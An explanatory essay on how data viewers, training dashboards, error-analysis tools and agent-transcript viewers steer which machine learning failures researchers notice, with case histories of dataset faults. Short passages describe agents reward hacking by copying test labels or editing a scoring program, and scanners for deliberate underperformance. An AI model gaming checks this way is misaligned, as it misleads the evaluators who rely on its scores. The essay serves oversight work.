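# How inspection tools shaped which failures machine learning researchers noticed

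## What inspection tools are and what they show

An inspection tool in machine learning is software that shows a researcher part of a dataset, a training run or a model's behaviour. Machine learning produces a model, which is a program, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. No programmer writes the model's rules by hand, so reading the code does not reveal whether those rules are right. A failure is any fault in data, code, model behaviour or evaluation that makes a result wrong or a model unfit for its purpose. It may be in one example among millions, in a few minutes of a training run that lasted days, or halfway through a long record of a model's actions.

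Machine learning researchers have too much data to look at all of it. *Facets* (Wexler, 2017), which announced a Google tool for browsing data, notes that a dataset can hold hundreds of millions of data points, each with hundreds or even thousands of features. A single record of a language model working through a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by Transluce, an AI research lab. Researchers therefore work from the part that their tools display. How much this selection determined which failures they found, and which they missed for months or years, depends on what each kind of tool displays and what they would have found without it.

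### One classifier from data to test score

An image classifier sorts pictures into named classes. In the lecture *Data Visualization for Machine Learning*, Viégas (2019) used a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky documented in 2009, fits that description. It has 60,000 photographs in classes such as cats, frogs and ships, and each photograph has a label, the name of the class a person assigned to it. The model learns from 50,000 of the images, the training set. Researchers reserve the other 10,000, the test set, to evaluate the model on images not used in training.

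Training data can contain several kinds of fault, and each needs a different view to find. A labeller may label a frog as a cat. The same photograph may appear in both the training set and the test set, so that a model can get it right by memorizing it. Most of the ship pictures may contain blue water, which then becomes a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no real connection with the task. Someone has to see the frog picture next to its label to notice the mistake. They have to compare images across the two sets to find the duplicate, since neither copy looks odd alone. The water is noticeable only when many ship pictures appear side by side, and perhaps not even then, because ships and water go together in life as well.

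Training runs in small steps. In each step, the model takes a batch of images and gives each of the ten classes a probability. The training program then computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong those predictions are, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual loss on one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. An untrained model that gives every class the same probability has *p* = 0.1 and a loss of about 2.30. At *p* = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools, defines an epoch as one complete pass through the dataset, and a run may take many. The average loss falls over time when training is going well.

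The loss also falls in many unhealthy runs. Suppose ninety-nine images in a batch have a loss of 0.05 and one has a loss of 5, meaning the model gave the labelled class less than a one per cent chance. The average is 0.10, the same as if the model had given all hundred labels a probability of about 90 per cent. The odd image could well be the mislabelled frog, but the curve doesn't show it. A bug in the loading code might also attach the wrong label to one image in fifty. The model still learns from the others and the loss still falls, though not quite as far as it should. This is a silent error, a fault in training that causes no crash and no obvious change in the usual curves. To see it, a researcher has to look at the images and labels as they enter the model, because the files on disk will look fine.

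At the end, the researcher runs the model on the test set and counts its mistakes. An accuracy of 90 per cent on 10,000 images means 1,000 mistakes. If the images are split evenly among ten classes, one model might make 100 mistakes in each class, while another gets nine classes perfect and misses every cat. Both have the same accuracy because it is an aggregate score, one number that averages over many cases. A breakdown by class would show the difference between the two models. It would not reveal the problem with the ships, because test photographs from the same source have the same water in them. To find that problem, the researcher would need pictures of ships on dry land, or perhaps a heat map, an image that marks the parts of an input said to have influenced a prediction.

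A benchmark is a set of test data or tasks, with a scoring rule, that many groups use to compare their models. A fault in a benchmark affects every comparison that uses it.

### Four families of tool

Data viewers are tools for browsing, sorting or searching the examples in a dataset. Facets, the tool that Wexler announced, has two parts. Facets Overview gives statistics and a histogram for each feature, shows training and test data side by side, and marks in red any figures that may indicate a problem, such as a high share of zeros. Facets Dive shows each example as a dot or, for images, a thumbnail, and the user can arrange and colour them by any recorded feature. Neither part shows how people collected the data or what they left out. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) explains that Dive works entirely in local memory, which keeps sensitive data private and makes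 browsing smooth but limits how much data it can hold. A researcher whose dataset is too large for this has to load a sample, and a random sample of 500 images from a training set of 50,000 has a one per cent chance of including any particular image.

Error-analysis tools start from the model's predictions. Error analysis is the study of which cases a model gets wrong and what they have in common, and its standard display is the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted one. Each cell counts how many cases of one class the model assigned to another, so the table keeps the pattern of errors that a single score throws away, as IEEE's *Confusion matrices* puts it in an introductory article. For the small classifier the table has a hundred cells. A researcher can see at a glance that the model takes some cats for frogs. The cell holds a count and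 no pictures, though, so it cannot settle whether the model or the labeller made the mistake. (Facets Dive can fill the cells with thumbnails, which is how Wexler's team came across a frog labelled as a cat in CIFAR-10.)

The What-If Tool, also from Google, plots examples with the model's predictions and lets the user divide them into slices, subsets whose members share a feature, such as X-rays from one hospital. It uses only inputs and outputs, so it works with almost any model but shows nothing of a model's inner workings. The user can slice by recorded features or by the model's results. If the dataset has no column for the hospital, the user can't slice by hospital. Here too, the user may see only a fraction of the data. Wexler and colleagues used 500 of the 16,281 data points in a census test set for their main demonstration.

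Training dashboards display loss and other measurements during training. The programmer chooses which quantities to record, the training program writes them to a file at intervals, and the dashboard plots each one over time. TensorBoard, which Google released in November 2015 alongside TensorFlow, its software for building models, worked this way. It could also display histograms of a model's internal numbers, sample images and a diagram of the model's structure. Hosted experiment trackers put the same curves on a website and keep the records of many runs together. Weights & Biases (2018) launched one for teams. The sample program on its software page logs only accuracy and loss. According to *Panels*, part of the Weights & Biases documentation, the tracker's automated mode gives every logged quantity its own panel, while the manual mode opens on an empty page. Neither mode shows a quantity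 that nobody logged, and a curve of averages does not show which examples produced it.

Large laboratories watch many more than two numbers. In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would buy Neptune, a tracker company. The two had developed tools to compare thousands of runs and analyse measurements across a model's layers, the stacked stages through which data passes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to keep the tools for its own use and wind down outside access, so other researchers may lose displays they had been able to use.

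Researchers use video and transcript viewers to inspect agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A language model needs a scaffold to work as an agent. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop. Researchers can watch a video of an agent playing a video game or steering a simulated robot. If the agent works in text, they can read its transcript, often called a log or a trace, which is the full record of its inputs, messages, tool calls and results.

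Suppose a benchmark task asks an agent to raise a small classifier's test accuracy, and the scoring program checks only the final figure. An agent that trains a better model passes, and so does one that finds the test labels and copies them into its program. Copying the labels is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the task. Both agents have the same pass rate, and the difference between them appears in the transcripts, which few people have time to read. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Introducing Docent* that a benchmark of 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces millions of tokens of output.

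A plain transcript viewer lists the messages in order and leaves the choice of what to read to the researcher. Newer tools put a language model in between. Docent, from Transluce, summarises, searches and groups transcripts. Inspect Scout, which the UK government's AI Security Institute and the software group Meridian Labs built together, runs scanners, language models instructed to search transcripts for one kind of problem. (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide to the work, also count simple keyword searches as scanners.)

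Omissions in these tools are harder to notice because the full transcript is still a click away. Meridian Labs describe Scout's viewer as listing scan results, each of which opens to show the scanning model's explanation with links to the messages it refers to. Readers have little reason to open a transcript in which the scanner found nothing. The scanner may also receive an incomplete transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool's documentation, the function that turns a transcript into text for a custom scanner drops system messages by default, and these usually hold the agent's standing instructions. Dubois and colleagues accept that nobody can read every transcript in a large set, but they want researchers to read some by hand before building any scanner, a step they say people are often tempted to rush or skip.

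### When the tools appeared

The confusion matrix is far older than the other tools in the table and came out of research on hearing. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had speakers pronounce sixteen consonants over distorted and noisy voice channels. Listeners had to guess every sound, and the researchers counted how often they mistook one consonant for another. Danhauer and Lucks (1987) traced the matrix to that study and wrote that clinicians and researchers had used it for three decades to condense raw data.

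| First release or publication | Tool | What it displays by default |
|---|---|---|
| March 1955 | Confusion matrix | A count for each pairing of true and reported class, without examples |
| November 2015 | TensorBoard | Charts of the quantities that the training program recorded, and a diagram of the model |
| 17 July 2017 | Facets | Statistics and a histogram for each feature (Overview); a dot or thumbnail for each example (Dive) |
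| 31 May 2018 | Weights & Biases | A panel for each logged quantity (today's automated mode) |
| 11 September 2018 | What-If Tool | The loaded examples with their predictions; for two yes-or-no classifiers, one model's scores plotted against the other's |
| 24 March 2025 | Docent | A model-written summary of the agent's key steps, linked to the transcript |
| 11 December 2025 | Inspect Scout | A list of scan results, each with a model's explanation and links to messages |

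In the table, Weights & Biases represents hosted trackers in general. Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), says in *We are joining OpenAI* that his company started in 2017. A release date is the earliest a tool could have influenced anyone outside its makers' circle, but it doesn't show how many people used the tool or how soon.

Defaults also change between versions. According to the release notes from Meridian Labs (2026), the version of 29 April 2026 opens transcripts with their branches expanded. It also fixed error markers that had wrongly flagged every model and tool event on the timeline.

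Meanwhile, evaluators were routinely using transcript tools. The sample configuration in *Running Scout Scans*, a guide from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes scanners for reward hacking, deliberate underperformance and broken test environments. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built its own tools and used them to find cheating in its evaluations, as *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. In June 2026, Transluce followed Docent with a framework for making such analysis verifiable, described in *Introducing Analysis Plans*.

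### Existing, noticed, explained

Stories about how a failure came to light often don't separate when it began, when someone noticed it and when someone explained it. A failure might begin when a labeller marks a frog as a cat. Someone notices it when they see that something is wrong, even if all they see is a poor score on cats. Someone explains it by tracing the symptom to its cause. According to the launch announcement, *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018), a Google team trying out the tool noticed that the team's model was ignoring an entire feature, and then fixed a bug in its code. The announcement doesn't date the bug, so readers can't tell from it how long the failure had lasted.

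The distinction matters when crediting a tool with finding a failure. If a dashboard gives the first hint of trouble and a data viewer reveals the cause, an account that mentions only the viewer overstates the viewer's role. A researcher who already suspects duplicates in the data and opens a viewer to confirm them might have done just as well with a short script.

Detection lag is the time between when a failure was first present and open to inspection and when someone reported it. It is hard to measure because people mostly leave no dated record of what they notice privately. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, and Wexler reported the mislabeled frog in 2017, a lag of eight years unless somebody reported it earlier in a place that few people read. Others may have seen the frog and not thought it worth mentioning.

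Several kinds of evidence bear on whether inspection tools affected which failures researchers noticed. Theories of attention predict where a display should lead its user to look, and they help define what would count as proof. Case histories supply names and dates, but they come mostly from people whose search succeeded, and some, including both Google announcements, come from the tool's makers. In experiments, researchers give a tool to some participants and withhold it from others, which isolates its effect better than case histories can, though usually on small tasks. Field studies record what practitioners look at in their ordinary work. Where AI systems now do some of the reading, researchers can compare what these systems flag with what human readers found in the same transcripts.

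## How a tool can steer attention, and what would prove that it did

An inspection tool can influence which failures a researcher notices in five ways. It may show only a few of the cases, or only an average over all of them. A search returns only what the user thought to ask for. Researchers pay more attention to the first screen than to the tenth, and they look less often when each look takes a long time. Several of these mechanisms usually operate together, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how large their effects are.

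### Sampling

Suppose a failure affects a share *p* of cases, and a reader who sees an affected case recognises the fault with probability *s*. One look at a randomly chosen case then finds the failure with probability *ps*. If the looks are independent, the reader misses it *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, and so catches it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

If labellers got 0.5 per cent of the small classifier's training pictures wrong, a reader who always recognises a wrong label has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one in 100 random pictures. For a 95 per cent chance, the reader has to look at about 598. A team that looks at 20 random pictures a week would need 30 weeks to see that many, so it could take several months to notice the errors without anyone being careless.

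Random looks needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure at least once:

| Share of cases affected | Reader always recognises it | Reader recognises it 70% of the time | Reader recognises it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 855 | 5,990 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 8,558 | 59,914 |

Surgeons have the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. By the same rule, after 600 pictures with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent.

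The 70 per cent column comes from experiments on visual search. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that detection fell from about 93 to 70 per cent when researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 50 to 1 per cent. Targets can be even rarer in real work. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention. All of these people knew what they were looking for, but a researcher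 browsing a dataset for anything wrong with it often doesn't, so *s* could be far below 0.7.

The formula covers only faults that a reader can recognise in a single case. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test pictures also appear in the training set. Someone who looks at 598 random pictures from each set has about a 30 per cent chance of seeing both copies of at least one shared picture, and would still have to remember the first copy when they saw the second.

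### Averaging

Suppose the classifier is right on 97 per cent of daytime pictures but only 60 per cent of night-time ones, which make up 5 per cent of the test set. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9515, or about 95 per cent. A reader couldn't tell from that figure that the model fails on two in five night-time pictures.

On a test set of 10,000 pictures, this model makes 285 mistakes on daytime pictures and 200 on night-time ones. Night-time pictures make up 5% of the test set but about 40% of the mistakes. A researcher who opens ten random mistakes can expect to see about four dark pictures, while one who opens ten random test cases will probably see none. A tool that lists mistakes can therefore show researchers the problem without changing the model or the data, although they still have to notice that the pictures are dark.

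Failures in small slices are harder to catch. If night-time pictures were only 0.5 per cent of the test set, the overall accuracy would be 96.8 per cent instead of 97. Two random test sets of this size could easily differ by that much by chance.

### Search

A researcher who suspects agents of copying the test labels might search their transcripts for the name of the label file. The search finds every agent that opened the file by name, but misses an agent that edited the scoring program to print 99 per cent whatever the model did. The researcher may then report that the transcripts show no cheating, after searching for only one kind.

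People also search less well for things they can describe only loosely. In *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory study modelled on radiology, twelve observers looked for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5 per cent of them and only 5 per cent of the specific ones. The gap closed when category targets were four times as common as specific ones, so rarity contributed to the misses as well as vagueness. Both problems apply when a researcher looks for "anything odd in this dataset".

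Finding one fault can also lead people to stop looking for others. Radiologists who have found one abnormality are much more likely to miss others in the same case. *Satisfaction of search*, an experiment that imitated medical image reading, linked such misses to people stopping early. A researcher who opens a data viewer to explain a poor score on cats and finds some mislabelled frogs might close it for a similar reason before finding any duplicates.

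### Ranking and default views

Suppose a viewer sorts the training pictures by loss, highest first. A frog labelled "cat" has a high loss if the model correctly recognises it as a frog, so it appears on the first screen. A ship that the model recognises only by the blue water around it has a low loss and appears near the end. A researcher who looks only at the first few screens would therefore see the wrong label but miss the model's reliance on the water, which is a spurious signal.

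Sort order can affect what a user sees more than sampling does. If 50 of 10,000 test pictures share a fault and the first screen has room for 20, a random order gives about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 appears there. Sorting the faulty pictures to the front guarantees that one appears, while sorting them to the back hides them all from a user who never scrolls. Default settings have a similar effect because a user has to know that there is something to change. For example, Inspect Scout's text function leaves out system messages unless the user asks for them.

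### Cost per look

Looking at 598 pictures for ten seconds each takes an hour and forty minutes, while reading 598 transcripts for twenty minutes each takes about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Few people will spend that long. Someone who spends one eight-hour day can read 24 transcripts, which gives them an 11 per cent chance of catching a failure that affects 0.5 per cent of transcripts.

A reader who uses model-written summaries instead, at two minutes each, can cover 240 transcripts in the same day. Even if half the summaries of affected transcripts leave the fault out, the chance of catching it rises to 45 per cent. The reader is more likely to catch the fault this way than by reading full transcripts until the summaries omit it nine times out of ten. But omissions are unlikely to be spread evenly over all kinds of failure. If the summarising model never mentions one kind, the reader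 has no chance of finding it, and will feel more confident that it isn't there after covering ten times as many transcripts.

### Instruments in other sciences

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described a drunkard who searches for his house key under a lamp, some distance from where he dropped it, because the light is better there. Kaplan thought that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled a good deal of research. Unlike the drunkard, a researcher looking for unknown failures doesn't know where they are, so it makes sense to start where looking is easiest. It would be a mistake, though, to find nothing there and conclude that there are no failures.

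Kaplan's "law of the instrument" is about skill. Give a small boy a hammer, he wrote, and the boy will find that everything needs pounding. Marshall (2011) reproduces the full passage in *Give a Small Boy a Hammer*. In it, psychologists selecting candidates for pilot training each propose the method they were trained in, whether depth interviews, projective tests or a statistical analysis of questionnaires. Kaplan did not think this entirely harmful, since somebody has to push each technique as far as it will go, but he objected to people who denied that the other techniques were science. On this view, two researchers with identical software may miss different things if one has spent years reading loss curves and the other reading examples.

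In *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of a biology laboratory, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar used the word "inscriptions" for the traces, tables and diagrams that instruments produce from physical materials. They observed that scientists tended to forget the steps behind a final diagram once they had it. A loss curve is an inscription in this sense. Researchers can argue about a bump in the curve without looking at any of the images it was computed from.

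*Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) describes how students at an archaeological field school recorded the colour of soil on a form. They held wet dirt under the holes in a Munsell chart, a standard set of colour patches, and looked for the nearest match. The patches are glossy and dirt never is, many samples fall between two patches, and two students could disagree about the same dirt. The form recorded none of this doubt. A column of labels in a dataset has the same defect, because the label "cat" looks equally certain whether the photograph was sharp or so blurred that the labeller guessed.

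The archaeologists also used a trowel to draw a line around any faint stain that might mark where a post once stood. The line helped others see the stain and made the archaeologist's interpretation more persuasive. A heat map or a scanner's link to a suspicious message could well have both effects. Goodwin applied the point to his own videotapes, writing that "any camera position constitutes a theory about what is relevant within a scene".

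His other case shows a limit to how much a tool can explain. At the 1992 trial of four police officers for beating the motorist Rodney King, both sides used the same videotape. The prosecution presented it as a brutal beating of a helpless man, and the defence as a careful response to a dangerous one. The difference came from the categories that the lawyers and their experts applied to the recording and the details they highlighted. Training and purpose therefore matter as well as the display, and Passi and Jackson's fieldwork on "data vision" starts from the same point.

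An instrument may exist for a long time before it leads to many discoveries. In "Microscopes", a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking writes that microscopes caused excitement in the 1660s but taught people few memorable facts until after 1860. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, which Hacking considers sensible because the instruments of the time mainly showed distortions produced by their own lenses. Better optical theory arrived in the 1870s, but Hacking gives the most immediate credit for the advance to aniline dyes, which made transparent living matter visible. It would therefore be wrong to credit the microscope alone. Similarly, a data viewer may get the credit for a discovery that became possible only when somebody added a column recording which hospital each X-ray came from.

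Hacking also argues that people learn to see through a microscope by working with it, not just by looking, which would mean that *s* depends on practice. Practice helps them tell real structures from artifacts, and so does a second instrument. Electron microscopes showed small dots in blood platelets, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the instrument had created them. Skaer fixed slices of platelet to a lettered grid and photographed the same squares by electron microscopy and by fluorescence, two unrelated physical processes. The dots appeared in the same places both times, which convinced him that the electron microscope had not created them. Researchers can likewise check a heat map or a scan result with a method that doesn't share its weaknesses.

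In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) makes a parallel argument about whole directions of research. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices, a central part of the work. Progress came after researchers in the 2000s began to use graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google needed 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

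Inspection tools probably influence research less than hardware does, and mostly by changing how much effort it takes to look at the data. Without a suitable chip an experiment may be impossible, but a researcher without a data viewer can usually write a short script to display some pictures. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) accepts that hardware guides research but adds, following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that a field's prevailing ideas shape its new tools. People may build a viewer for wrong labels because they already worry about labels. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery double-edged, since it speeds up the work that suits current machines and can delay the rest. A popular viewer could likewise speed up the discovery of failures it displays well and delay the discovery of others.

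None of these works measures how often a display changes what someone finds, but they make it plausible that tools steer attention and suggest where to look for the effect.

### Rival explanations

A discovery that follows the release of a tool may have another cause, such as a change in incentives. The group that publishes a benchmark gains little from reporting its faults, while a competitor with a poor score has a strong reason to look for them. If someone reports a failure soon after money or reputation came to depend on the benchmark, the new incentive may explain the timing better than the new tool does.

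Someone who finds a failure with a tool may also have suspected it already. *Great expectations* reports that small differences in what experimenters told people to expect had a major effect on their visual search when they got no feedback. But when a display held two targets, the low-expectation and high-expectation groups found both about equally often, 56 and 53 per cent of the time. Still, when a researcher finds a failure in a viewer after a colleague's warning, rather than while browsing, the warning deserves part of the credit.

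Luck plays a larger part in finding failures than most discovery stories suggest. Suppose ten groups each read 100 random cases from a dataset in which 0.5 per cent are faulty. On average, about four groups will see a faulty case, even if all ten use the same viewer with the same care. The chance that at least one group sees one is over 99 per cent. The groups that see one may praise the viewer in print, while the others have nothing to report.

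Finally, some failures appeared only with more capable models. An agent can't copy the test labels until it can search a file system and write a working program. A transcript viewer built years earlier would not have shown this behaviour, so the lack of earlier reports would not mean that anyone had overlooked it.

### Four tests for a case history

A tool's arrival can explain when people noticed a failure only if the failure already existed, so the first step in any case is to check which came first. If people had used a dataset for years and someone found its fault soon after getting a new viewer, the timing suggests that the viewer helped.

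The next question is whether someone could have seen the failure without the tool, and how much work that would have taken. Almost any fault in a file is visible in principle, but finding it might take a ten-line script or six months of reading by hand. The tool deserves much more credit if it replaced the reading.

The researcher who found the failure must also have used the tool. The best evidence is a record from the time, such as a screenshot or the methods section of a paper. A tool's popularity in the year of the discovery doesn't prove that the researcher used it. It matters, too, whether the researcher used the tool to notice the failure or only to explain it afterwards.

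The fourth test is the length of the detection lag. A long lag means that people missed the failure or kept quiet about it, but it does not by itself show why. Comparing it with the lags of similar failures that the tool does not display is more informative. If researchers find old labelling errors much faster after a viewer for wrong labels appears, but find old duplicates no faster, the viewer is a good candidate for the cause. If they find both faster, a growing number of researchers or a new interest in data quality would explain the change equally well.

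The CIFAR-10 frog does well on three of the tests, since it was older than Facets, Wexler's team was using Facets when they found it, and the lag was eight years. It does less well on the remaining one, because Facets made the frog easier to find, but anyone patient enough could have found it with a short script that displayed every picture labeled "cat". The lag may also be partly due to incentives, since one wrong label in 60,000 hardly affects anyone's results.

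Random assignment addresses several rival explanations at once. If a researcher gives everyone in a group the same faulty data but gives the tool to a random half, suspicion, incentives and skill should be similar on average in both halves, and a large enough group keeps chance differences between them small.

### Failures that nobody has found

Case histories have a selection problem because they can include only failures that some tool, person or accident revealed. If most of the known failures were found with data viewers, the reason could be that viewers are effective, that most failures are in the data, or that researchers rarely look anywhere else. Hooker has the same difficulty with hardware and writes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

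Selection also makes detection lags look shorter than they are. Suppose two failures date from 2015, and researchers reported one in 2017 but still haven't noticed the other. The recorded average lag is two years because it includes only the first failure. The true average is already much longer and grows every year that the second failure stays hidden.

Researchers can estimate part of what they have missed. Suppose one reader finds 20 faulty cases in a dataset, a second reader working separately finds 15, and 10 cases are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's cases, which suggests that the second reader finds about half of all the faulty cases. The total would then be about 30, and the two readers together have found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the readers' chances of finding a case are independent. If both use the same viewer, they will tend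 to find and miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low. Two readers with different tools give a better estimate, for much the same reason that Skaer used two kinds of microscope.

Another method is to plant faults. A researcher could change 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels and count how many of the changed labels colleagues find with a given viewer. The count would directly measure how well the viewer helps people find wrong labels, but the researcher can't use this method to test for kinds of faults they haven't thought of.

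## Case histories: failures found by looking at the data

### A hundred questions read by hand

In 2015, DeepMind researchers released the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a reading test made from news articles and the bullet points that summarise them. A program deleted one name from a bullet point, and a model had to find the missing name in the article. The program also replaced every name with a numbered marker such as "@entity14", so that a model could not answer from general knowledge. Nobody had to write any questions, so the dataset could grow to about 1.4 million of them, according to *NewsQA* (2016).

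In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 random questions from the CNN part of the dataset, then about a year old, and sorted them by what a reader would need to answer them. In 54, a single sentence of the article matched or paraphrased the question. Another 19 offered a partial clue, and only two required the reader to combine sentences. The researchers judged the remaining 25 unanswerable, or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. In eight of the 25, the program that replaced names with markers had made mistakes. One question asked which rapper had cancelled a show for "@entity280", while the article described a star cancelling a show for "@entity249". A reader had no way of knowing that both markers stood for the same organisation.

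Each question is a small text file, and the paper lists the file names of all 100, so anyone with a text editor can repeat the exercise. If a quarter of the questions are faulty, someone who reads 11 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty question. The failure probably went unreported for a year because few people read the questions closely, or because those who did kept quiet, and a better viewer would have done little to change that.

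The hand-read sample suggested that models had much less room to improve than their scores implied. The best earlier result for a single model on the CNN questions was 66.8 per cent, and Chen and her colleagues' neural network reached 73.6 per cent. On the sample, the network correctly answered 70 of the 75 answerable questions and four of the other 25, so Chen and her colleagues concluded that models were already close to the ceiling. Because the sample had only 100 questions, the true share of bad questions could plausibly lie anywhere between 17 and 34 per cent, but even the lower figure would greatly reduce the room for improvement. Later in 2016, *NewsQA* cited the analysis as showing that the task needs only limited reasoning, and introduced a new test in which answers are often longer phrases and the model gets no list of candidates.

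### X-ray labels that a radiologist could not see

Anyone who reads English could have found the faults in the CNN questions, but checking the labels of ChestX-ray14 required an expert. The US National Institutes of Health released the dataset in 2017, first with eight kinds of finding, as *ChestX-ray8* (2017) describes, and later that year with 14. It holds 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program produced the labels from the text of radiologists' reports alone, searching for keywords and discarding negated ones. In November 2017 *CheXNet* (2017) reported a model trained on this dataset that beat the average radiologist at detecting pneumonia.

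A month later, on 18 December, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner published a blog post on the dataset's problems. One figure, which *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints, shows X-rays labelled "atelectasis", a partial collapse of the lung. Red boxes mark the wrong labels and orange boxes mark the doubtful ones. The problems took about seven months to detect.

*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) followed with a fuller study, which is also a chapter of Oakden-Rayner's 2021 thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*. Oakden-Rayner first browsed about 100 images per class to learn what tended to go wrong, then drew a new random sample of 50 per class and checked whether each image showed the finding in its label. The check used a lenient rule, which accepted anything that could plausibly be the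 finding, and a stricter rule that was closer to ordinary clinical practice.

| Label | Correct by the lenient rule | Correct by the stricter rule | Figure from the dataset's makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | none |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
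| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Hernia | 94% | 78% | none |

The keyword program mislabelled images because it did not distinguish emphysema, in which the lungs are damaged and overinflated, from "subcutaneous emphysema", in which air is trapped under the skin. Of the images it labelled as emphysema, 86 per cent showed the skin condition. The makers' own figures came from a different collection of X-rays and measured how well the program mined the text, so they could be excellent even when the labels did not match the images.

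One radiologist made all the judgements behind these percentages, 50 images per class leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way, and the check could not count findings that the labels had missed. Even so, the gaps for cardiomegaly and atelectasis are too wide to be due to chance. The labels were more accurate in MURA, a set of arm and shoulder X-rays that radiologists had labelled while looking at the films, but they marked as abnormal only 60 per cent of the studies in which Oakden-Rayner saw degenerative joint disease.

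Test scores did not reveal the wrong labels, because the same program had labelled the training and test images. A model that learned to reproduce the program's mistakes scored higher. Looking at the images would not have helped most machine learning researchers either, because their chance of recognising a wrong label (*s* in the sampling formula) was close to zero. The remedy was to bring in people who could read the images. The Radiological Society of North America ran a pneumonia competition on the same X-rays with new labels from radiologists, and more than 1,400 teams registered. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes evaluating models against the agreed judgement of a panel of radiologists.

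### A viewer that nobody reported from

The Tiny Images dataset contained slurs for 13 years, even though its users had a data viewer. *Tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007) described a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures gathered from internet search engines. The finished dataset held about 80 million. The team had a program download pictures for each of 53,464 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs. Researchers used the dataset as a benchmark, and CIFAR-10 descends from it.

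*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) gave counts and examples of images filed under racist and misogynist words in the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under one racial slur. As far as Prabhu and Birhane knew, nobody had audited the dataset before. But according to The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already had a web page where anyone could search and browse 2.2 million of the images. A screenshot of that page in the article shows the pictures filed under "whore".

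After The Register contacted MIT, the university took down the page and the dataset at the end of June 2020. Torralba told the reporters that the lab had not known about the offensive material and should have screened the images by hand. In a formal statement, the maintainers said they would not try to do so now because there were 80 million images, each so small that people can have difficulty recognising the content, and manual inspection, "even if feasible, will not guarantee" complete removal. In 2007 Torralba and colleagues had emphasised how well people recognise scenes at this size. The two statements can both be true because recognising a typical street at 32 by 32 pixels is much easier than certifying that none of millions of pictures is offensive.

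The maintainers' reason for withdrawing the dataset instead of cleaning it does not explain why they hadn't noticed the slurs, which appeared as ordinary text in the list of categories. At one second per word, a person could read all 53,464 nouns in about 15 hours, and a short script could compare them with a list of known slurs much faster. The search page was a poor tool for finding slurs because it displayed one only to someone who typed it in, which few people would have had a reason to do.

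Prabhu and Birhane had a reason to look. The team behind ImageNet, another large image dataset built on WordNet, had recently reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and concluded that only 158 should remain. Prabhu and Birhane cite that review and then checked other datasets that took their categories from WordNet. Prior suspicion therefore explains the timing of the discovery better than any tool does.

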